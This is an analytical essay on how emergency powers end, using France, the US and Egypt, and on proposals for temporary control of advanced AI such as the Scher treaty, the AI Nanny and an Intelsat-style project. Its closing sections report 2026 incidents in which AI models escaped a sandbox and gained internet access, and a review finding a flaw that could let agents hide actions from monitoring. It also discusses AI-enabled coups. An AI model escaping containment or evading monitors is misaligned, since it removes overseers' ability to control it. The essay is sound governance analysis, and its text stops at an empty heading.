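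Parliament never shortened an extension the government requested, and in July 2016 it granted six months when the government had asked for three. It also did not check the facts independently. Before each vote, the government sent information to the Council of State, which advises it on bills and is also the highest administrative court. The Council agreed every time that the emergency was still justified, and members of parliament then relied on its opinion. In effect, the government itself still certified that the emergency continued, even though two other institutions had approved its finding.

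Any sixty members of the French parliament could have asked the Constitutional Council to review a law extending the state of emergency before it took effect. Prime Minister Manuel Valls urged them not to in November 2015, and they never did. People affected by the emergency later brought their own challenges, and the Council ruled against parts of the law in nine cases. It usually postponed the effect of its rulings, so the people who had brought those cases gained nothing from winning.

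French administrative courts reviewed individual house arrests and searches. In December 2015 the Council of State told them to check strictly whether each measure was necessary and proportionate. A study of 775 decisions found that the courts often applied a looser standard and that almost half the decisions cited unsigned notes from the intelligence services. The Council of State also let officials use emergency powers for purposes unrelated to terrorism. Police had put climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference, and officials later used the powers to clear part of a migrant camp at Calais and keep football fans away from matches.

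France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, although terrorists were still attacking the country. A law of 30 October had moved its main powers into ordinary law, so officials could now restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship, set up security zones and search homes without a declared emergency. The new powers were narrower in some respects, since officials could use them only to prevent terrorism and needed a judge's permission for searches. A sunset clause would have ended them in 2020, but parliament postponed that date and made them permanent in 2021.

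The same carry-over of powers followed the emergencies in Egypt and Syria. Limits on how long an emergency may last cannot prevent it, because they apply only while an emergency is in force. The *Paris Minimum Standards*, a set of human rights rules for emergencies quoted by the Transnational Institute, would forbid a government to maintain any emergency measure afterwards. But a parliament can always pass a similar measure as an ordinary law, and sometimes it should, if the measure is useful and courts can review it properly. Carry-over is most worrying when legislators adopt the powers in exchange for ending an emergency, since they may then compare the new law with the emergency rather than with the law that preceded the emergency.

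### The US National Emergencies Act of 1976

In the United States, the president renews his own emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act, he must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. He can prevent this each year by publishing a short notice.

According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), presidents had declared 91 emergencies by late June 2026, and about 48 were still in force. The number still in force is uncertain because presidents have neither renewed nor formally ended a few emergencies, such as the one declared over swine flu in 2009.

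The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. In November 2025 Trump renewed the emergency for another year, to its forty-seventh anniversary. He gave as reasons that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981 (American Presidency Project 2025). A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed renewal, but the next notice continued it anyway, and the Brennan Center still lists it.

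The total makes the United States look more like Egypt than it is. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and they do not let the president detain his opponents or postpone elections. But they show that requiring annual renewal achieves little when the same person holds the powers and signs the renewal.

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such resolutions to override the executive. Congress amended the Act two years later, and since then the president has been able to veto a resolution that ends an emergency. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

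FreightWaves' *House votes to overturn Trump's tariffs on imports from Canada* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 219 to 211 in February 2026 to end the emergency behind those tariffs. Six Republicans voted to end it. Overriding a veto would have taken 287 of the 430 votes cast, 68 more than the resolution received. The Senate, which had passed similar resolutions, would also have needed a two-thirds majority. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep an emergency in force with the president's support, whereas 21 could end one under Ackerman's escalator. Congress ended only one of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list, the Covid-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023.

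The Supreme Court has limited what a president can do with an emergency more effectively than Congress has. In early 2026 it took away Trump's power to impose tariffs under the main emergency statute, a decision that Mayer Brown's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update* (2026) calls a landmark. But the emergency he had declared over trade deficits stayed in force, and he renewed it in March. He also imposed new tariffs under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that limited them to 150 days. When that period ended in July, he announced further tariffs under another section of the act that has no such limit, according to Richardson's *July 26, 2026* (2026).

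Reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to start enacting limits. His proposals include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer judicial review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). If Congress had to approve each renewal, a divided or inattentive Congress would let emergencies lapse instead of prolonging them. But a president can veto this reform too, so it would need either a two-thirds majority in both houses or a president willing to limit his own powers.

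### Rules that need a legislature or court outside the ruler's control

Renewal by parliament and judicial review depend entirely on bodies that the ruler does not control, which Mubarak's parliament and Myanmar's tribunal were not.

Requiring larger majorities for later renewals can work even if the ruler's party controls parliament, as long as the opposition holds enough seats and its members can safely vote against the government. Egypt's 2008 renewal won about 75 per cent of the votes cast, which would have satisfied South Africa's rule but not the last step of Ackerman's, which requires 80 per cent. However, a government that needed 80 per cent would have had a stronger reason to rig elections, so such rules also depend on someone outside the government to keep elections fair.

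A fixed end date depends least on other institutions until it arrives, because nobody has to vote and everyone can see when it has passed. If the ruler ignores the date, a court, a legislature, the army or a crowd still has to make him comply. Keeping emergency powers out of ordinary law requires a legislature that will reject the new law or a court that will strike it down. France had an elected parliament and independent courts throughout its emergency, and most of the powers still became permanent.

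## Proposals for temporary control of advanced AI, and how each would end

Some researchers want governments to hold advanced AI back, or to put it under central control for a time, because they fear that developers will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable system pursues the goals people intended, which is called the alignment problem. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might disempower or kill everyone. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Competition adds to the danger because any company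 or country that slows down alone expects a rival to overtake it. A halt that binds everyone, or a single supervised project, would end the race and give people time to work on alignment.

Either plan needs a steward, meaning a person, company, state or other body that controls advanced AI and says it does so on behalf of others. Advocates usually describe this control as temporary. It raises the same questions as an emergency: what would end it, who would certify that the conditions for ending it had been met, and what happens if nobody certifies this.

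### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. They concede that no government has the political will to adopt it now. The full draft of November 2025 has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in it as guesses.

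The treaty would limit how much computation goes into training an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Parties would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Owners of more than sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. People could keep using existing AI systems.

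Parties would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five H100s after one year, about two after two years, and single chips by the third. The ban is meant to keep inspectors from eventually having to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. If the ban were only partly effective, the halt would require more surveillance the longer it lasted.

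An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council would act only by consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### Duration, review and withdrawal

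Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration" and names no event that would end it. This clause is common in treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Convention's parties wanted to ban chemical weapons permanently, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that ends once development is safe. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which they borrow a good deal, took effect in 1970 with a fixed term, and its parties extended it indefinitely only in 1995.

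Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, to which the Council must invite all parties. The conference assesses whether the agreement is achieving its purposes but cannot change the text. Amendments need the consensus of the Council, which may ignore the other parties' recommendations. As long as the Council has two members, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place against the wishes of every other country. Under Ackerman's escalator, by contrast, a minority can end an emergency.

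The draft has a sunset clause for urgent changes to the training limits, but the halt itself continues by default. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must permanently disable its larger AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or send them abroad to a place the Council approves. After leaving, it still faces "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI facilities, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the disarmament duties go further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties, but they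 want high barriers to withdrawal because one departure could restart the race.

Article XII sets clearer terms for ending an attack on a data centre than the treaty sets for ending the halt. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop without delay once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. The treaty could have provided an end condition and a certifier for the halt as well.

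### What would count as safe enough

Scher and colleagues discuss how the halt might end, in their paper but outside the treaty text. The conditions "may include" a strong field of alignment research with a several-year record of solving its problems. They might also include an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might want unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability dealt with first. Scher and colleagues add that the details "remain open to debate".

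Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a monitored project exists. Establishing that alignment methods work on a superintelligence is harder, because researchers can test them only on weaker systems until somebody builds one. No society has ever fully solved the problem of concentration of power, so a government that wanted to keep the halt could always argue that this condition remained unmet.

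An appendix outlines a path in six stages. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that block safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. The appendix doesn't specify who would decide that the fifth stage is complete. Under the treaty's voting rules, the Council would decide, and it could lift the halt by amending the treaty or simply by agreeing to raise the training limits.

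Scher and colleagues leave the end open partly because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might also be too short. They would rather prepare for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier. They also see the need for consensus to relax the limits as a strength, because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure.

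This argument is stronger than the usual case for prolonging an emergency. If the danger is extinction, nobody can correct the mistake of ending the halt too early. Ending it too late would also be costly, since people might die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure, but the survivors could still change course. (A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will weigh these costs differently.)

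However, the argument only supports keeping the ban by default, not the stewards. A treaty could leave the ban on large training runs in force while requiring the other parties to renew the Council's mandate every few years. The draft sets a fixed term for the director-general but not for the members of the Council.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan makes some kinds of authoritarian abuse possible, but they think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That may well be right, but it is only a reason to prefer their treaty to no treaty, and doesn't show that the treaty is better without an end condition.

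The halt might also end without any finding. Scher and colleagues note that leaders could come to fear a secret project so much that they abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the statement in October 2025. The first signatories included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) puts the number of signatures at more than 133,000.

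The statement is one sentence long, so it would be unfair to expect it to set out a procedure. Under its wording, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, which makes them necessary but not sufficient for lifting it. A government could accept that scientists and the public were both satisfied and still keep the ban without contradicting the statement. The ban would also continue if nobody ever made a finding that the conditions had been met.

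The statement also does not specify who would certify that its conditions had been met. A survey of researchers could measure scientific consensus, but someone would have to choose which researchers to ask and how much dissent to allow. Public support is easier to measure, by poll or referendum, but it is unclear whether one country's public could consent for the rest. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Public opinion would have to change a great deal before there was public buy-in for building superintelligence.

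Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Their list of possible conditions for lifting it includes a consensus about alignment methods but omits public support, the one condition that people outside governments and laboratories could have certified themselves, by voting.

Conditions of this kind predate the statement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites a proposal for a moratorium on training above a certain amount of computation "until experts and policymakers are confident" that developers can build and deploy more powerful systems safely. This condition at least specifies whose confidence matters, but it also lets the policymakers who run the moratorium help judge when it should end.

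### The AI Nanny and the long reflection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that an AI act as steward in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, including more powerful AI, until people understood those technologies better.

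Goertzel's AI Nanny would be programmed to give up control of the world within 200 years, a deadline that most other proposals lack. In the cases of Taiwan and Egypt, a handover means giving power to a government that answers to the public, but the AI Nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI.

The deadline is also only as reliable as the programming. Goertzel wanted to give the system strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing things that a large majority of people would oppose. If developers could be sure that these inhibitions would last two centuries in a system more intelligent than themselves, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem and would have less need of a Nanny. If the inhibitions failed, nobody would be strong enough to enforce the deadline.

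The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", which Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020). Once humanity was reasonably safe from extinction, it would put off irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while people worked out what kind of future they wanted. The proposal covers much more than AI, but one of the postponed decisions would be whether to let superintelligent systems shape the future. The reflection would end when people were confident enough about what to do, but neither philosopher says which body would have the authority to decide that they were.

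In a 2021 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the reflection would take far more control than its supporters imagine. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, so preventing irreversible change would mean restricting much of ordinary life. He thought this would require something close to a world government, which would probably not allow the reflection to end. A defender could reply that the reflection need only rule out a few drastic steps, such as settling other star systems, and could leave everything else alone. That would require a much smaller regime, but somebody would still have to decide which steps were too drastic and when to permit them, and Hanson's doubt that a regime would let the reflection end would also apply to whoever decided.

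### Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964

None of these plans has been carried out. Intelsat, an international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, did operate under temporary terms that favoured one country, which then gave up much of its control. However, Intelsat did not involve an emergency, since no government claimed that a danger had to pass before the terms could change.

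In 1964 the United States, which had a long lead in satellite communications, signed an interim agreement with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the agreement. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. It could block any decision, but it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes to make fourteen kinds of important decision. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had provided for in 1962, managed the satellite system.

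Intelsat's signatories expected to renegotiate after about five years. According to a 1969 Comsat document in the online archive COMSAT History, the technology was developing too fast for anyone to foresee what a long-term agreement should contain. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to convene a conference.

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. The negotiations took 27 months, as the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT History, though the chairman of the American delegation had thought one meeting might be enough. The permanent agreement came into force in February 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and took management away from Comsat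 over a transition that lasted until 1979.

### Why the United States kept its promise

The January 1969 deadline does not explain this result on its own. It was a deadline only for a report, and American control continued on the old terms for four more years while the governments negotiated. Taiwan's Temporary Provisions also had a review date, but they stayed in force after it passed. Still, Intelsat's deadline set when the argument would start and who had to start it, so the United States could not delay quietly.

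The other members could also hurt American interests if the United States broke its promise. The United States needed their agreement to reserve radio frequencies and build ground stations on their territory. It could have built a system alone but had chosen a multilateral one largely to win goodwill during the Cold War, and keeping control would have damaged that goodwill. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone expected their technology to catch up.

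Besides, the United States had already got most of what it wanted. Forethought explains that American officials cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve poor countries as well as rich ones. They tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible because they knew the permanent terms would be worse for the United States. By 1973 Intelsat had covered every continent for more than three years. The United States lost influence, but it remained Intelsat's most powerful member and went on using the satellites, so its security did not suffer.

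Forethought's evidence is mainly about why the United States made the promise, and one case cannot show which of these conditions was essential. The partners' bargaining power probably mattered most, because without it the Americans could have attended the conference and agreed to nothing.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks a similar arrangement could govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. According to a summary in its *Article Series* on the subject, Forethought wants the arrangements to be "explicitly interim" because the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress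 accelerated sharply enough.

The 2026 note, which Forethought presents as work in progress, includes a treaty in plain English. Nine founding members, led by the United States, would develop AGI together and stop training the most advanced systems outside the project. Votes would depend on equity, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of it. Definitive arrangements would replace the interim ones within five years of AGI being developed, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when developers had reached AGI.

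The committee can bring forward the end of the interim period by recognising AGI, but it cannot delay the end past 2045 by withholding recognition. If it recognised AGI in 2032, for example, the members would have to finish by 2037. This arrangement is better than one that keeps control in place until somebody declares a condition met.

But the treaty does not say what happens if the date is missed, and unlike the 1964 agreement, it does not require anyone to report or convene a conference. Amendments would need two thirds of the votes. If the members adopted the definitive arrangements by amendment, the United States could block them, since the other members together would have at most 48 per cent.

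Five years is also a long time after AGI, because Forethought expects that superintelligence might follow quickly. The members could then still be negotiating about control of the project when the United States no longer needed them. Forethought recognises that other countries could lose their leverage. They have more leverage now than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, but that dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips. The United States would also have less reason to trade later influence for early control if its dominance grew over time, whereas in 1964 everyone expected it to shrink.

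The note therefore proposes building the partners' leverage into the project's hardware and software. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted AI models, and using the models would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. These controls might provide the leverage over AI that radio frequencies and ground stations provided over satellites. But they would have to work against the project's most powerful member when it had the most to gain from disabling them.

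### End conditions compared

| Arrangement | Who holds control | End condition | Type | Certifier | If nobody certifies it, or the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher agreement, treaty text | The United States and China at first | None | Silent | None named; the Council could lift the halt by consensus | The halt continues |
| Scher agreement, accompanying paper | The same | Possibly a record of success in alignment, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a monitored project | Finding | None named | The halt continues |
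| Moratorium cited in the 2023 treaty draft | An international organisation | Experts and policymakers are confident of safety | Finding | Unspecified experts and policymakers | The moratorium continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support, as minimum conditions | Finding | None named | The prohibition continues |
| AI Nanny | An AI system | Transfer to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Dated | The system itself | Nobody could enforce the date |
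| Long reflection | Not stated | People are confident enough about the future they want | Finding | None named | The reflection continues |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, with some allied influence | A permanent agreement, after a report due by 1 January 1969 | Dated, for the report only | The member governments | The interim terms continued until 1973 |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | A coalition in which the United States has 52 per cent | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest | Dated; a finding can only bring the date forward | An expert committee, for the arrival of AGI | Silent |

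## Whether AI risk could become a standing reason to keep control

Most proposals for temporary control of AI leave open who would decide that the danger had passed. If the stewards decided this themselves, they could cite the danger from AI to justify keeping control, much as Taiwan's rulers cited the Communist rebellion and Egypt's cited terrorism.

1. The risk is serious. If advanced AI could kill everyone or help somebody seize a country, very strict control over it may be justified.
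2. The risk has no natural end. There is no enemy who can surrender, and each new system may have abilities that nobody tested for in the last one.
3. The people who hold the most capable systems know most about the risk, and everyone else depends on them for evidence.
4. Their own work produces part of the risk. A steward who keeps developing AI will probably keep having accidents with it.
5. A steward who also certifies whether the danger persists can therefore always find grounds to stay in control.

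The conclusion is that stewards would have an opportunity to stay in control, though some may not want to. This conclusion doesn't follow if another body, with its own access to the evidence, decides when control ends.

The argument also holds if the risk is smaller than some people fear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity below that of an asteroid strike. If he is right, strict control is unjustified, but a steward could still defend it to a frightened public. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity and another 46 per cent thought it moderately or significantly likely.

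### Where the argument comes from

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has linked emergency powers to the fear of extinction. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, summarises his article warning that politicians tend to reach for more power in a crisis. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call existential risk "the perfect excuse" for this reflex, because greater fear makes strong powers easier to justify. They add that the organisations that create such hazards, including large technology firms and powerful states, often also control surveillance.

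Their main precedent is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack, and to surround the weapons with unprecedented secrecy. The threat has never ended, and presidents still have that authority. But elections have continued on schedule, and no president has used the threat to stay in office after his term ended. A permanent danger therefore need not postpone a handover of power if elections continue.

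The claim that the risk has no natural end comes partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps advancing, somebody will eventually discover something that devastates civilisation unless the world has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. As Cremer and Kemp point out, he thought worldwide surveillance might sometimes have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. On that view, a long period without disaster is no reason to dismantle the surveillance, because the next discovery might be the devastating one.

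Bostrom left open whether such surveillance would be desirable overall and acknowledged that it could protect despots. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats would use the idea anyway. They would rather governments stop dangerous technologies than watch everybody. But a ban also needs a body to administer it, such as the council in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a state. One way is to gain sole access to systems that are better than human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Company heads or officials could demand such access "on security or productivity grounds". The paper is mainly about seizing power, but people could use the same excuse to keep power they already have under a standing emergency.

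Forethought also gives a reason to think a steward with advanced AI would be harder to remove than Mubarak was. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of some South Korean commanders who refused in 2024. A ruler who had replaced such commanders with AI systems loyal to him would not face that obstacle. This would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and armed forces willing to deploy it.

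An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and hurried laws that outlast the fear. It adds that in a panic, experts might dismiss public input, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. The essay also criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews without a hard sunset clause. That seems a little harsh, since most safety laws have no expiry date and an elected parliament can amend them. A missing sunset clause matters more when the law gives power to people who could prevent its repeal. The essay warns equally against governments doing too little, and blames industry lobbying for the defeat of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

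The conclusion that a steward could use all this to postpone a handover indefinitely is an inference from these works and from the emergencies in Taiwan, Egypt, Syria and Myanmar. There is no direct evidence, because nobody has yet held superintelligence in trust for the public.

### An illustration: waiting for three quiet years

Suppose a treaty ended control of AI after three consecutive years without a serious AI incident. No government has proposed this rule, and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate how long it can take to meet an end condition that sounds reasonable.

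Let *p* be the probability that any given year is quiet, and assume the years are independent. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the average number of years it takes to get one, two and three quiet years in a row.

A run of three has to begin with a run of two, which takes E₂ years on average, and then needs one more year. With probability *p* that year is quiet and control ends. With probability 1 − *p* there is an incident, the count returns to zero, and the whole wait starts again. Therefore

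E₃ = E₂ + 1 + (1 − *p*)E₃, which simplifies to E₃ = (E₂ + 1)/*p*.

By the same reasoning, E₂ = (E₁ + 1)/*p* and E₁ = 1/*p*. Substituting these gives

E₃ = 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³.

A rule that required five quiet years would add 1/*p*⁴ and 1/*p*⁵.

| Chance that a year is quiet | Average wait for three in a row | Average wait for five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 4 years | About 7 years |
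| 0.5 | 14 years | 62 years |
| 0.2 | 155 years | 3,905 years |

These are averages, so an actual wait could be much shorter or longer. At a probability of 0.5, control has a one-in-eight chance of ending after the first three years.

The wait depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Most years may be quiet if only events that kill people count, but few will be if every attempt by an AI system to leave its test environment counts. A steward who can reinterpret the word "incident" could turn a four-year rule into a 155-year rule without changing the text. The wait also grows with the number of developers. If one company has a 0.8 chance of a quiet year, the average wait for three quiet years in a row is about five years. If four such companies must all be quiet in the same year, and their accidents are independent, the chance of a quiet year falls to 0.41 and the average wait rises to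 about 23 years.

The assumption that the years are independent is probably false. Developers learn from accidents, which would make later years safer and shorten the wait, but they also build more capable systems, which could make later years more dangerous and lengthen it. An undiscovered flaw might also cause trouble for several years in a row.

Stewards and companies would also have reasons to distort a count of incidents. Stewards who wanted to keep control could report every minor accident, and companies that wanted to escape restrictions could hide serious ones, so someone independent of both would have to do the counting. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but it may arrive while the danger is still severe.

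### Objections to the analogy

A government that lifts an emergency too early can usually declare another, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies. If the danger is extinction, one mistake could be final. A steward might therefore be right to extend control every year for decades, yet outsiders might be unable to distinguish that steward from a ruler who had invented the threat.

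As with Scher's treaty, this argument supports keeping the restrictions more than it supports keeping the steward in control. A company could let a public body decide who uses a dangerous model, and that body could leave every restriction in place. But the new controller might let someone steal the model, or might use it to seize power. A steward could therefore have an honest reason to wait for a more trustworthy recipient, though that wait could also go on indefinitely.

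Another objection is that companies are not states. OpenAI cannot arrest its critics, ban political parties or postpone an election. Its customers can go to a competitor, its employees can leave, and a government can regulate it. The comparison with emergency rule is much closer for a state-run AI project, or for a council of governments like the one in Scher's treaty. It would become close for a company only if the company gained the sort of abilities that Forethought describes, or if a government came to depend on it so completely that it could no longer refuse its demands. (The difference also has a less reassuring side. Since the public doesn't elect a company's leaders, there is no election at which it could remove them.)

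Competition may also give AI companies the opposite incentive from emergency rulers. Mubarak would have lost useful powers by ending the state of emergency. A company that withholds a product loses revenue and may lose its lead, so its more likely mistake is to release the product too soon. This objection is persuasive while several companies are racing, but it would be much weaker under a single international project, which would have no rivals and so would lose little by delaying.

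The effect of competition also depends on whom a restriction binds. A company that pauses its own training puts itself at a disadvantage, so it has a strong reason to resume. If it instead keeps its strongest system to itself, much of the burden falls on other people, and the company may gain an advantage. Emergency powers mostly restrict people other than those who hold them, so exclusive access resembles them more closely than a pause does.

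### Telling prudence from entrenchment

Outsiders cannot tell whether strict control is still needed by waiting to see if disaster follows. Slate (2023) observes in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* that a government that foresees and prevents a catastrophe also prevents the event that would have shown it was right to act. A quiet year under strict control may mean that AI has become safe, or that the control is working. Egypt's government could likewise have credited its emergency rule when the attacks largely stopped after 1997.

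One way to test whether a restriction is still needed is to remove it. For example, a steward could open a hacking tool to a few more users, watch for misuse, and restrict it again if necessary. This is too risky where a single failure could be fatal, so in those cases outsiders have to judge the steward by how it behaves.

| What outsiders can examine | Evidence of prudence | Evidence of entrenchment |
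|---|---|---|
| Whom the restriction binds | The steward limits its own use as well | The steward uses the system freely and keeps others out |
| The end condition | The steward published it in advance and keeps to it | The steward replaces it when it comes within reach |
| Access to evidence | Outside evaluators can examine the systems and check repairs | Outsiders see only the steward's summaries |
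| Scope | The restriction covers the dangerous ability | The restriction extends to harmless uses or to critics |
| Who decides | The steward would let another body take over the decision | The steward treats any other decision-maker as a danger |

None of these signs is conclusive. A careful steward may have to keep details secret, since a published description of a flaw can help an attacker. It may also change its condition for ending the restriction because it has learned something. The most useful evidence is probably whether the steward gives another body any control over the decision while the restriction stays in force. A steward worried only about safety should accept this if the other body is competent, but one that wants to stay in charge would lose some of the control it is trying to keep.

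Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, let outside groups test them, and report how they use computing power. It advises governments not to centralise AI in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. The exception is sensible, but any steward would claim to meet it, so someone else needs to judge whether centralising is necessary.

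In its later policy article, Forethought expects that a government would probably design an AI project in response to a crisis, using whatever plans already existed. Egypt's leaders similarly turned to a law from 1958 after the president was assassinated in 1981. Forethought therefore wants someone to draft a better template now, with sunset clauses, mandatory outside audits and a board that includes several parties.

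### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

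The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the September pause ended. OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October.

This case fits two steps of the argument well. The danger arose from OpenAI's own work, and the company appears to have decided for itself when training was safe to resume. But it used that authority to end the pause within weeks, whereas the rulers of Egypt and Myanmar used theirs to prolong emergencies for years. The quick restart is to be expected if competition makes companies impatient. It doesn't show how OpenAI would behave if it had exclusive control over something others wanted.

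Outside evaluators got some access. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

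The review shows that outsiders can learn things about a steward's systems that the public would not otherwise know, which weakens the claim that everyone must rely on the steward's word. But the reviewers could not stop OpenAI from resuming training. If OpenAI had made the restart conditional on the reviewers checking the repairs, someone outside the company would have certified the end of the pause. The repairs may well be sound, and the vulnerabilities in the review may not have been the ones that led to the pause.

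### Calls to slow down and restricted access

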